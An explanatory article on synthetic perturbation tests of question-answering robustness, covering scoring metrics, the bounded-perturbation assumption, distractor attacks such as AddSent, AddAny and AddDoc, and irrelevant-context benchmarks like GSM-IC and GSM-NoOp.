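# Synthetic text perturbations for testing the robustness of question answering, from early neural models to large language models

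## What a perturbation test is, and what it assumes about the correct answer

A perturbation test measures how well a question-answering system handles changes to its input. The tester takes a question with a known correct answer, uses a fixed procedure to edit the question, the accompanying passage or the answer options, and checks whether the system still answers correctly. The edit, called a perturbation, is synthetic if a rule, a search or a model produced it, and natural if it comes from text that people wrote or revised. Researchers first ran these tests on neural reading-comprehension systems, which find answers in a given passage, and now run them on large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots.

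Researchers perturb test items because an ordinary test score is an average over a fixed set of items, and a system can score well by using cues that happen to work on those items, such as picking the name nearest to a word from the question. Editing an item can remove the cue, but it can also remove the original answer, and then someone has to decide what the correct answer is now. Most perturbation tests reuse the old answer key, so their results are valid only to the extent that the old answers are still correct.

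This section uses one invented example throughout. The passage is "Ada Kessler designed the Velden Bridge, which opened in 1931." The question is "Who designed the Velden Bridge?" The answer that the test counts as correct, known as the gold answer or gold label, is "Ada Kessler".

### Task formats and scores

In extractive question answering, the system must copy its answer from the passage as an unbroken run of words, called a span. The standard dataset is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Other workers answered the development and test questions again, so those questions have several gold answers. The system gets no list of candidates and must choose among all possible spans. According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, one advantage of this format is that spans are easier to score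 than free-form answers.

A multiple-choice question lists its possible answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes two usual ways of scoring the model's choice. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the model outputs a single letter, which the scorer compares with the correct one. On some other benchmarks, the scorer takes the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. Either way, the summary figure is accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly.

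In free-form question answering, the model can write any answer, whether or not it is given a passage. Even a SQuAD question becomes free-form when a chatbot answers it in full sentences.

Two scores dominate the extractive format. Exact match gives 1 if the prediction equals a gold answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words: the scorer drops punctuation and articles, treats prediction and gold answer as unordered bags of words, and combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted words that occur in the gold answer) with recall $R$ (the share of gold words that occur in the prediction):

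$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the system answers "the engineer Ada Kessler". Scoring drops the article, which leaves three words. Two of them match the gold answer, so $P = 2/3$. Both gold words are present, so $R = 1$ and $F_1 = (2 \cdot 2/3)/(5/3) = 0.8$. Exact match is 0. If an item has several gold answers, the system receives its highest score against any of them.

If a chatbot answers "Ada Kessler designed the Velden Bridge, which opened in 1931," the response is correct, but F1 falls to 0.36 because only two of its nine counted words are in the gold answer. For conversational models, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) therefore replaces F1 with inclusion match, which checks only whether the response contains one of the gold answers. Inclusion match is lenient enough that the wrong response "Tomas Brandt, not Ada Kessler" would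 pass.

The choice of score matters more in a perturbation test than in an ordinary one. If an edit makes the model's answers wordier but still correct, F1 drops, and the tester mistakes a change in style for a weakness in reading.

A second language model can also mark the answers. In *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), the judge model compares the answer with the reference using a strict prompt, which accepts only full matches, and a permissive one, which also accepts partial matches. If there are several references, the highest rating counts. Such judges also make errors. The experiment in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) started from 100 questions with known answers and corrupted the answers step by step, which gave 500 versions at five levels of falsehood. A good judge's score should fall steadily as the level rises. The correlation between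 score and level was −0.63 with a small Gemma 3 model (4 billion parameters) as judge, against −0.82 for a pipeline in which a 12-billion-parameter Gemma split the answer into sentences and a separate classifier checked them. The two Gemma models differ in size, so the method does not explain the whole gap, but direct judging generally did worse in the study. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey of the field, had already named the lack of a reliable way to compare two open-ended texts as a main obstacle for generated text, because it makes robustness hard to define.

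### The adversary as a function

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave the perturbation test the form that most later work on question answering has kept. An item is a triple $(p, q, a)$ of passage, question and gold answer. A system $f$ maps $(p, q)$ to a predicted answer, and $v$ scores that prediction against $a$ (in their case by F1). Standard accuracy over a test set $D$ is the mean score:

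$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a), f\big)$$

An adversary $A$ is a function that takes a triple and returns a new triple $(p', q', a')$. Adversarial accuracy is the mean score on what it returns:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big)$$

The adversary $A$ need not use its argument $f$. If it ignores $f$, it makes the same edits for every system, so the tester can compute the perturbed test set once and publish it. An adversary that uses $f$ can try several edits on the system and keep the most damaging, as Jia and Liang's AddSent does with its distracting sentences. Scores against this second kind of adversary are almost guaranteed to be lower, so comparing them with scores against the first kind is a mistake, and an easy one to make when both are reported as "accuracy under attack".

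The function returns a new answer $a'$ along with the new text, but the definition does not require $a'$ to equal $a$. Treating them as equal is a separate decision, and the problems start with it.

Jia and Liang set two requirements. The new triple must be valid, meaning that a human would judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$. It must also be "somehow" close to the original, though they fix no measure of closeness here. The closeness requirement stops the adversary from swapping in a harder question from another exam, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the edit. Validity matters because an invalid triple can make the test mark correct answers as wrong. If an edit makes the answer key wrong on 10 of 100 items, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90, and the tester reports a 10-point weakness that doesn't exist.

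### The bounded-perturbation assumption

Checking validity by hand is slow. Most testers take a shortcut, which is to keep the edit small and assume that the answer survives. Write $x$ for the whole input (passage and question together), $y$ for its gold label, and $d$ for some measure of distance between inputs. The bounded-perturbation assumption is then:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon: \quad y' = y, \quad \text{so a robust model has } f(x') = y$$

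Wang and colleagues call this a relatively simplified assumption and trace it to image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network assign a label of their choosing. They found one for every image and every network they tried. In one figure, the network AlexNet classified a column of altered pictures as ostriches, although the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and a person could hardly see it. This counts as a failure of the network only if the altered pictures still show what the originals did. To support that assumption, Szegedy and colleagues appealed to the common experience that imperceptibly tiny changes "do not normally change the underlying class".

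Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a firmer reason. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by less than that, the change is too small to be recorded, and a classifier has no good reason to react to it. The change is therefore measured by the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ has a physical meaning.

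The physical reason does not apply to the same paper's experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the full range. They argued instead that the digits are practically black and white and that people can still read them, so the bound rested on human judgement. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) names the choice of norm and radius as the main difficulty in the definition and settles it with a rule of thumb, under which the label counts as unchanged if the perturbation is ten times smaller than the average change needed to turn a training image into one of the opposite class.

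The assumption covers every $x'$ within the radius, so readable examples at a given $\varepsilon$ do not establish it. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) took an MNIST digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit, and moved the first towards the second without leaving the permitted radius. With a max-norm budget of 0.3, little more than Goodfellow's 0.25, human raters saw a different digit in 21% of cases. With a limit on the number of altered pixels (about 26 on average), they did so in 55%. So the assumption can fail for images too, when $\varepsilon$ is large and the edit is chosen carefully. A textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), avoids the problem by making "within distance $\delta$" and "of the same true class" separate conditions in its definition of an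 adversarial example, whereas a test that relies on the bounded-perturbation assumption checks only the distance and presumes the class is unchanged.

### Why text is different

For images, we can safely assume that a change smaller than the sensor's precision leaves the correct answer the same. Text has no such threshold. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways text differs from images. Text is discrete, so a word can't be changed by 1/255 as a pixel value can. Readers see the edit, which may leave a non-word or an ungrammatical sentence. The edit can also change the meaning so much that even a person no longer answers correctly.

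A deeper problem is that the size of an edit doesn't show how much it changes the meaning. Adding one word to the example, "Ada Kessler never designed the Velden Bridge", removes the answer to the question, while rewriting the whole sentence as "The plans for the Velden Bridge, open since 1931, came from Ada Kessler" preserves it. Any limit on the number of changed words that allows the harmless rewrite also allows the reversal. Limiting changed characters has the same problem, since changing 1931 to 1937 replaces only one character but makes the date false. Jia and Liang drew this same contrast with vision, and added that precise automatic paraphrase is hard because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

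Testers have therefore replaced the numerical bound with a bound on meaning. Wang and colleagues describe attacks on text as preserving the meaning of the sentence, even though anyone can see the edit. Some attacks rely on habits of human reading, such as tolerance for letters in the wrong order. This works fairly well for a typing error in a long word. But the numerical bound was useful in vision because a computer could check it without understanding the picture, while a bound on meaning needs a judge who understands the text. The survey cites a study of several existing methods in which a significant share of the edited examples either no longer had their supposed label or divided the human raters (a section below covers such audits).

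### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

Saying that an edit changed "nothing important" can mean that it is meaning-preserving (the text still means the same thing) or label-preserving (the original gold answer is still correct). Wang and colleagues treat meaning preservation as a relation between the two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and label preservation as a relation between the two answers, $y$ and $y'$. The table applies both terms to the bridge example, and the question in every cell is "Who designed the Velden Bridge?"

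| | Original gold answer still correct | Original gold answer no longer correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning kept** | Passage becomes "The plans for the Velden Bridge, open since 1931, came from Ada Kessler." Gold answer: still "Ada Kessler". | Passage unchanged, "Ada Kessler designed the Velden Bridge, which opened in 1931." The item is multiple-choice, with A = Ada Kessler and B = Tomas Brandt, and the two options swap places. Gold letter: was A, now B. |
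| **Meaning changed** | Passage becomes "Ada Kessler designed the Velden Bridge, which opened in 1937." Gold answer: still "Ada Kessler". | Passage becomes "Tomas Brandt designed the Velden Bridge, which opened in 1931." Gold answer: now "Tomas Brandt". |

The top right cell, where the meaning stays the same but the correct answer changes, is nearly empty in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that preserving the meaning mostly guarantees the same label. Most exceptions come from answer keys that store a position or a string of characters instead of the answer itself. A tester who swaps multiple-choice options, for example, has to update the letter in the key. In the extractive format, shortening "Ada Kessler" to "A. Kessler" in the passage deletes the gold span, even though the passage still means the same thing.

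The bottom left cell matters most for what follows because it holds a large part of the tests. AddSent belongs there because the sentence it adds gives the passage more information. Whether an edit belongs there depends on the question. Moving the opening to 1937 doesn't affect the answer to "Who designed the Velden Bridge?" but changes the answer to "When did the Velden Bridge open?" A procedure that edits passages without taking the questions into account can therefore be label-preserving for some items, but not in general.

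Authors use these terms differently. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call a perturbation "semantics-preserving" if it leaves the expected gold answer unchanged and removes no information needed to answer. This is label preservation under the definitions above, and the change to 1937 would meet their definition.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

A system can fail in two opposite ways. It is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the edit gives no reason to, for example by answering "1931" after the passage is reworded to say that the plans came from Ada Kessler. The opposite failure, called overstability (or undersensitivity in some papers), is keeping the same answer when an edit changes the fact the question asks about, such as still answering "Ada Kessler" when the passage says that Tomas Brandt designed the bridge.

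Suppose that appending "Tomas Brandt designed the Velden Harbour" to the original passage changes the answer to "Tomas Brandt". Jia and Liang reasonably attribute this kind of error to overstability, because the system treated a sentence about the harbour as though it were about the bridge and so missed a difference that matters. The error also looks like oversensitivity, since the answer changed when it should have stayed the same. Overstability is the cause they infer, and a changed answer alone does not settle which cause was at work.

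Testing only with label-preserving edits can reward a model for ignoring its input. Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that produces the same output for every input, which is useless even though no perturbation can change its answer. Their experiments found a milder form of this in real networks. Digit classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable than classifiers without that training to edits that changed the digit, because they had learned to ignore differences that matter. Similarly, a question answering model that has memorized "Ada Kessler" from its training text and answers without using the passage would pass every test with label-preserving edits to the passage. To catch it, the tester needs edits with $y' \ne y$, for which the correct behaviour is $f(x') = y'$. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend both kinds of test.

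### Ways of reporting the result

The most common measure is the accuracy drop, which is the score on the original items minus the score on the perturbed ones. It can be absolute (in percentage points) or relative to the original score. A fall from 80 to 72 and a fall from 40 to 32 are both 8 points, but the relative losses are 10% and 20%. Wu and colleagues use relative change to measure robustness. Relative change makes weak systems look worse, while absolute change can make them look more robust than they are because they have few correct answers to lose.

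When each item has several perturbed versions, the tester also has to choose between average and worst-case accuracy, and the worst case can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and each question is then reworded in three ways. Each rewording causes errors on a different 5 of those 90 questions and corrects none of the original errors. Accuracy is then 85% on each set of rewordings, so the average and the worst single set are both 85%. But the model answers only 75 questions correctly in all three rewordings, so accuracy is 75% if each question is scored by its worst version. The drop from the original 90% is therefore 5 or 15 points, depending on the measure.

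For each family of perturbations, Romanou and colleagues report the drop to the lowest-scoring member and the range between the best and worst members. A larger family has more chances to include a low-scoring member, so these figures are not quite comparable across families of different sizes. For reordered options, *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) compared metrics by how well they tracked the full rate of answer changes and the accuracy on the original order. Change rates computed from a few orderings predicted the full rate well but were less informative about accuracy than other metrics. Among the metrics, worst accuracy performed best when the options were rotated through all positions.

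All of these are net figures, and a net figure can hide most of what happened. Perturbations repair wrong answers as well as breaking right ones. An item whose answer goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, is a flip. Consider a model that answers 70 of 100 items correctly before the edit:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
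| **Wrong before** | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| **Total** | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Ten correct answers became wrong and eight wrong answers became correct, so accuracy fell by only 2 points, from 70% to 68%, even though 18 answers flipped. A user who relied on one of the 70 originally correct answers had about a 14% chance (10 out of 70) of getting a wrong answer after the perturbation. This percentage is known in work on adversarial attacks as the attack success rate. It leaves out the eight corrected answers, so the same experiment can be reported as a 2-point drop in accuracy or a 14% attack success rate.

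The 2-point drop is also weak evidence that the edit did net harm. If breaks and repairs were equally likely, 18 flips would split 10 to 8 or more unevenly about four times in five.

Repairs can be nearly as common as breaks, even though any change to a right answer breaks it, while a wrong answer on a four-option item is repaired only if it changes to the one correct option. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern in model compression, where engineers store a network's weights at lower precision. With the text unchanged, accuracy moved by 2% or less in most of their comparisons, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. This happens because wrong answers tend to have a smaller top margin, the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and the next. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong,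 and under one 4-bit scheme 5.0% of the right answers changed, against 13.2% of the wrong ones. Somewhat over a third of the wrong answers that change become correct, so repairs and breaks roughly cancel. A typing error that slightly shifts the probabilities should have much the same effect, though their compression data cannot confirm it.

Papers also differ on what counts as a flip. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised their multiple-choice counts by a further 20 to 40%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) includes them. It defines the flip rate as the share of questions for which the chosen option changes at all as the options rotate through the positions. It tracks options by their content and ignores their letters, which deals with the top right cell of the earlier table. This flip rate can be computed without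 an answer key, and the accuracies under any two rotations cannot differ by more than it. However, it does not measure quality, since a model that picks the same wrong option every time has a flip rate of zero.

Answers can also flip without any edit, because many language models sample their output and can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and say they cannot separate this randomness from the effect of the perturbation. They therefore treat the instability they measure, which they break down with a variance decomposition discussed later, as an upper bound. In the 100-item example, the tester would want to run the unedited questions a second time. If 15 answers flip there too, the edit accounts for very few of the 18 flips.

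## Adding a distracting sentence

Because automatic paraphrase is unreliable, Jia and Liang left the original passage unchanged and added one sentence to the end. Their adversary turns $(p, q, a)$ into $(p + s, q, a)$, where $p$ is the passage, $q$ is the question, $a$ is the gold answer, and $s$ is a sentence that shares many words with the question but is about something else. A system that understands the passage can ignore $s$, but one that looks for the sentence most similar to the question will probably copy its answer from $s$.

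The new item is valid as long as $s$ does not contradict the gold answer. Jia and Liang call such a sentence compatible. "Tomas Brandt designed the Velden Harbour" is compatible with the bridge example, while "Tomas Brandt drew the plans for the Velden Bridge" is not. They admit that adding $s$ at the end of the passage is somewhat arbitrary, but readers expect a first sentence to introduce the topic, and a sentence in the middle can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

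### AddSent in four steps

The main adversary, AddSent, builds its sentence out of the question. Jia and Liang's running example is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

Step 1 alters the question so that a statement made from it will be about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. It replaces names and numbers with a near neighbour in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words from similar contexts lie close together. Replacing "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign" gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If this step changes no words, AddSent returns the original item, which still counts towards the adversarial score even though it is no harder than before.

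Step 2 supplies a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly from automatic labels for names and parts of speech, and chose one fake answer for each by hand. In the example, the software recognised the real answer only as a proper noun, so the fake answer is "Central Park", the one chosen for that type.

Step 3 joins the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten grammar rules. One rule turns "what/which [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]". In the example, this rule produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

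Step 4 fixes grammatical errors caused by incomplete rules and parser mistakes. Five crowdworkers each edit the raw sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible. AddSent tries each remaining sentence on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If none remain, it returns the original item.

The sentence is still odd after the repair. Parks don't have television divisions, so a human reader might dismiss the claim without comparing it with the question. A plausible distractor would probably be harder for people.

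### How much access each variant needs

AddSent queries the system a handful of times, once for each approved sentence, whereas AddOneSent adds one approved sentence at random and so doesn't query the system.

AddAny drops grammar altogether and searches for whatever string of ten words does the most damage. It starts from ten random words out of the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, an older collection of English texts. Then it visits the ten positions in random order. At each one it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, holds the other nine positions fixed, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1:

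$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{\hat a} P_f(\hat a \mid p+s,\, q)\; F_1(\hat a, a)$$

Here $P_f$ is the probability that the system assigns to each possible answer $\hat a$. The search needs these probabilities because the F1 of the top answer changes only when the top answer itself changes, so F1 alone could not distinguish between most word changes. AddAny stops as soon as the top answer has no word in common with the gold answer. If this has not happened after three passes over the positions, it adds four more random starting strings and makes up to three further passes on all five. For a question with ten different words, one pass over one string takes roughly 300 queries, and an item that goes through every pass takes more than 5,000.

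AddCommon runs the same search but does not draw words from the question. The scores below are means over the four systems that Jia and Liang attacked with all four methods. The mean for AddOneSent is calculated from the systems' individual scores.

| Adversary | Text added | Access to the system | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, at random | None | 43.4 |
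| AddSent | The most damaging approved sentence | A few answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Probabilities, thousands of queries | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | Probabilities, thousands of queries | 6.7 |

### Results for systems and for people

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 random items from SQuAD's development set. They developed the attacks using single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published systems. Across all sixteen systems, mean F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent, and the best system reached only 46.6. Mean F1 under AddOneSent also works out to 46.6, so about 29 of the 39 lost points came from adding any approved sentence and 10 from choosing the worst one for each system.

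When AddSent broke a correct answer, the system's new answer overlapped the added sentence in 96.6% of cases. Word overlap between the question and the text also largely explained which answers broke. The question shared a run of four words with the original passage 41.5% of the time when the BiDAF ensemble kept its right answer, against 21.0% when its answer became wrong. The ensemble also kept its right answer more often on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the distractor to share with it. Word overlap also explains the gap between AddCommon and AddAny, which differ only in whether the search can use the question's words.

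AddAny's 6.7 is the most dramatic figure but weaker evidence about reading in general. Strings that brought the single Match-LSTM down to 7.6 left the single BiDAF at 57.1, so the search had mostly found weaknesses specific to one network. AddSent's choices transferred better to another model. The sentences most harmful to the single Match-LSTM left the single BiDAF at 40.3, below the 45.7 it scored with random approved sentences.

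Crowdworkers answered the same questions, three per item, and their majority vote scored 92.6 F1 on the originals, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent. Most of the 13-point fall on AddSent is an effect of the scoring, which takes the worst result over as many as five versions of an item, each answered by a different group of people. If each group independently made mistakes on a random 5% of items, whatever the text, at least one of five groups would be wrong on 23% of them ($1 - 0.95^5$). A trained network always gives the same answer to the same text, so its worst result over five versions does measure the effect of the text.

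AddOneSent compares people and systems more fairly because it uses a single version of each item. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen systems lost about 29. People's mistakes also differed from the systems'. When people went from right to wrong under AddSent, their wrong answer came from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

To check validity, Jia and Liang read 100 items on which AddSent had turned a correct answer from the BiDAF ensemble into a wrong one. They found one incompatible sentence, in which AddSent had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic", so the new sentence still answered the question. Seven others had small grammatical errors. A second sample of 100, from AddAny, contained no incompatible sentences, as expected for gibberish. One case in 100 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 5%, but even that would explain only a small part of a 39-point drop. The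 sample should also overstate the rate, because it included only items the system got wrong, where incompatible sentences should be more common.

### Retraining on distractors

The obvious remedy is to put distractors into the training data. Using crowdworkers on the whole training set was too expensive, so Jia and Liang ran only the first three steps of AddSent on it, then trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples. F1 rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on AddSent and fell only from 75.8 to 75.1 on ordinary questions.

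They then changed two superficial details of the attack to create AddSentMod, which placed the distractor at the beginning of the passage and used a different list of fake answers, with "Charles Babbage" instead of AddSent's "Jeff Dean". The retrained system scored 39.2 on this version, barely above the 34.3 of the system trained without distractors. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a short list of names.

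Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues. Their AddSentDiverse inserts the distractor at a random place and draws each fake answer from the real answers of the same type in SQuAD's training data. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF three times, with distractor items making up 20% of the data in the second and third runs:

| Training data | Original items | AddSent (end) | Same, at the start | Same, at random | AddSentMod |
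|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Position was the stronger of the two cues. A system trained with distractors only at the end lost nearly 28 points when they moved to the start, while one trained with random positions but a fixed list of fake answers lost less than 4 when the list changed. However, all these test sets follow the same rules as AddSent, so the last row shows robustness only to distractors of that kind and may not hold for those written by people.

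Wang and Bansal also examined the errors that remained after they had added features marking synonyms and antonyms. Nearly two thirds were on questions the system also got wrong without a distractor. In a third, the system took its answer from the distractor, but some of those distractors were malformed sentences that did answer the question. Jia and Liang could disregard such items when the drop was 39 points. But invalid distractors make up a larger share of a system's errors once it resists most of the valid ones.

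Training on unanswerable questions might teach the same lesson without any distractors. SQuAD 2.0, a later edition of the dataset, includes questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable but that the passage cannot answer. A system has to notice small mismatches between question and passage to spot these questions, and an AddSent sentence contains the same kind of mismatch. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained three pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT) on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0 and attacked them with sentences much like AddOneSent's.

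The extra training helped RoBERTa resist the distractor only when the model could not declare a question unanswerable. With that option available, its score fell from 91.5 to 70.5 after training on SQuAD 1.1, and from 84.8 to 58.0 after SQuAD 2.0. The SQuAD 2.0 version changed from the right answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of the questions, and to a wrong span on only 8.0%, so most of its new errors came from rejecting the distractor without selecting the correct sentence. When Tran and colleagues removed the option, this version scored 91.4 without the distractor and 75.1 with it, compared with 70.5 for the SQuAD 1.1 version. BERT and SpanBERT improved in the same way, as did the averages over five other datasets, where the mean drop shrank from 15.2 to 11.4 points.

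This gain requires knowing in advance that every question has an answer, which a user asking real questions usually does not know. Tran and colleagues then designed an attack to exploit the weakness. They turned the question into a statement with "not" in front of an adjective, and the three SQuAD 2.0 models, again allowed to answer "unanswerable", lost between 57 and 61 points. Around 40% of all questions went from a right answer to "unanswerable". Their printed example is slightly flawed, because a careful reader could take the added sentence to contradict the passage. The passage says that a discussion tries to stay independent of the choice of encoding, and the gold answer is "encoding". The added sentence says that "base64 choice is typically left not independent", and base64 is an encoding.

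### Distractors for questions that need two documents

Each question in HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions, comes with ten documents rather than a single passage. The questions are designed to require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and the other eight documents are irrelevant. One question amounts to asking where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. According to one document, he worked for Tata Consultancy Services, and according to another, that company has its headquarters in Mumbai. But no other document mentions a headquarters, so a system can find "Mumbai" without reading about Warrier. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a shortcut of this sort in 26 of the 50 questions they sampled.

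Their adversary, AddDoc, removes the shortcut by adding a fake document. It copies the second document and replaces "Mumbai" with "Delhi", a nearby word in GloVe's embedding space. The copy still describes Warrier's employer, which would make Delhi a second valid answer, so AddDoc also replaces the company's name with the title of a random article. The result is a consulting firm called Valencia Street Circuit with headquarters in Delhi. AddDoc also includes the real article with that title, so that an unfamiliar title does not give the fake away. Each added document replaces an irrelevant one, which keeps the total at ten.

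When Jiang and Bansal added four fake documents for every real one that contained the answer, a standard system's exact match fell from 42.32 to 26.67. Of the answers that became wrong, 96.3% came at least partly from a fake document. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 items by hand and found nothing that contradicted the gold answer. The drop understates the problem for questions with a shortcut, because comparison questions, up to a fifth of the set, were left unaltered.

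Training on fake documents brought the standard system back to 37.65. Training it to mark the sentences that contain the evidence, as well as the answer, gave 34.00 under attack. Combining the two gave 44.65, slightly above the standard system's original score on ordinary items. Training to mark the evidence encourages the system to use the first document, which training on distractors alone does not do. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) examines plausible multi-hop distractors of this kind for large language models.

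### Word problems with an irrelevant sentence

Much of the work with large language models moved from passages to arithmetic, where numerical answers are easy to score. The usual source is GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 grade-school word problems. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds one irrelevant sentence to 100 of these problems, just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is. The added sentence is that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. This makes him only 14 years older than Claire, but Jessica is still 24.

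The sentences come from templates with three settings. The topic is either that of the problem or an unrelated one, such as somebody's shoe size. The person is either new or described by their connection to someone in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor"). The number may or may not be within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution. Combining the settings gave 58,052 problems, called GSM-IC. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the solution, then tested a random 4,000 problems, about 40 versions of each original.

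Their main model was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, and they compared several ways of prompting it. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model a solved example with its intermediate steps. Least-to-most prompting has the model list simpler sub-questions first. Self-consistency draws 20 solutions and takes the most frequent answer.

| Prompting method | Original problems (%) | With an irrelevant sentence (%) | Problems solved in every version (%) |
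|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| Chain of thought, self-consistency | 96.0 | 88.1 | 30.0 |
| Least-to-most, self-consistency | 99.0 | 93.4 | 45.0 |

The last column is the worst-case score, which is severe because a problem counts only if the model solves all of its versions, of which there are about 40. Chain of thought solved 6% of the problems in every version, or 33% when only the sentences on unrelated topics were used. The middle column better shows how often a single stray sentence does harm, but it is also affected by how the problems were selected. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so the set includes problems solved by a narrow margin but omits most of those missed by a narrow margin. Almost any change to the text would therefore lower the score somewhat.

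That can't be the whole explanation, because the kind of sentence made a large difference. Accuracy with chain of thought was 80.7% when the added sentence was off the topic and 63.1% when it was on it. Names related to those in the problem lowered accuracy by about 8 points compared with new names, and numbers of similar size lowered it by about 4 points compared with numbers far outside the range. Some solutions used the number from the added sentence directly. After a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months, one least-to-most solution had Maria buying soap every 10 months and arrived at $960 a year instead of the correct $48. The chain-of-thought solution to the same problem didn't use the 10 but still gave a wrong answer of $96.

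Changing the prompt helped somewhat. Adding the line "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Using a solved example that contained a distractor instead raised it to 76.8%. Neither change reduced accuracy on ordinary problems. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 samples per problem, at least one had the right answer for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could nearly always find the solution, but the distractor made it do so less reliably.

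### GSM-NoOp

In GSM-IC the added sentence usually concerns a person or a thing outside the calculation. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, attached the extra information to a quantity that the calculation does use. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues named the set GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing, and built it on their own variants of GSM8K problems, which have new names and numbers (a later section covers those replacements). These variants are the right baseline for the effect of the extra clause:

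| Model | Without the clause (%) | With the clause (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% |

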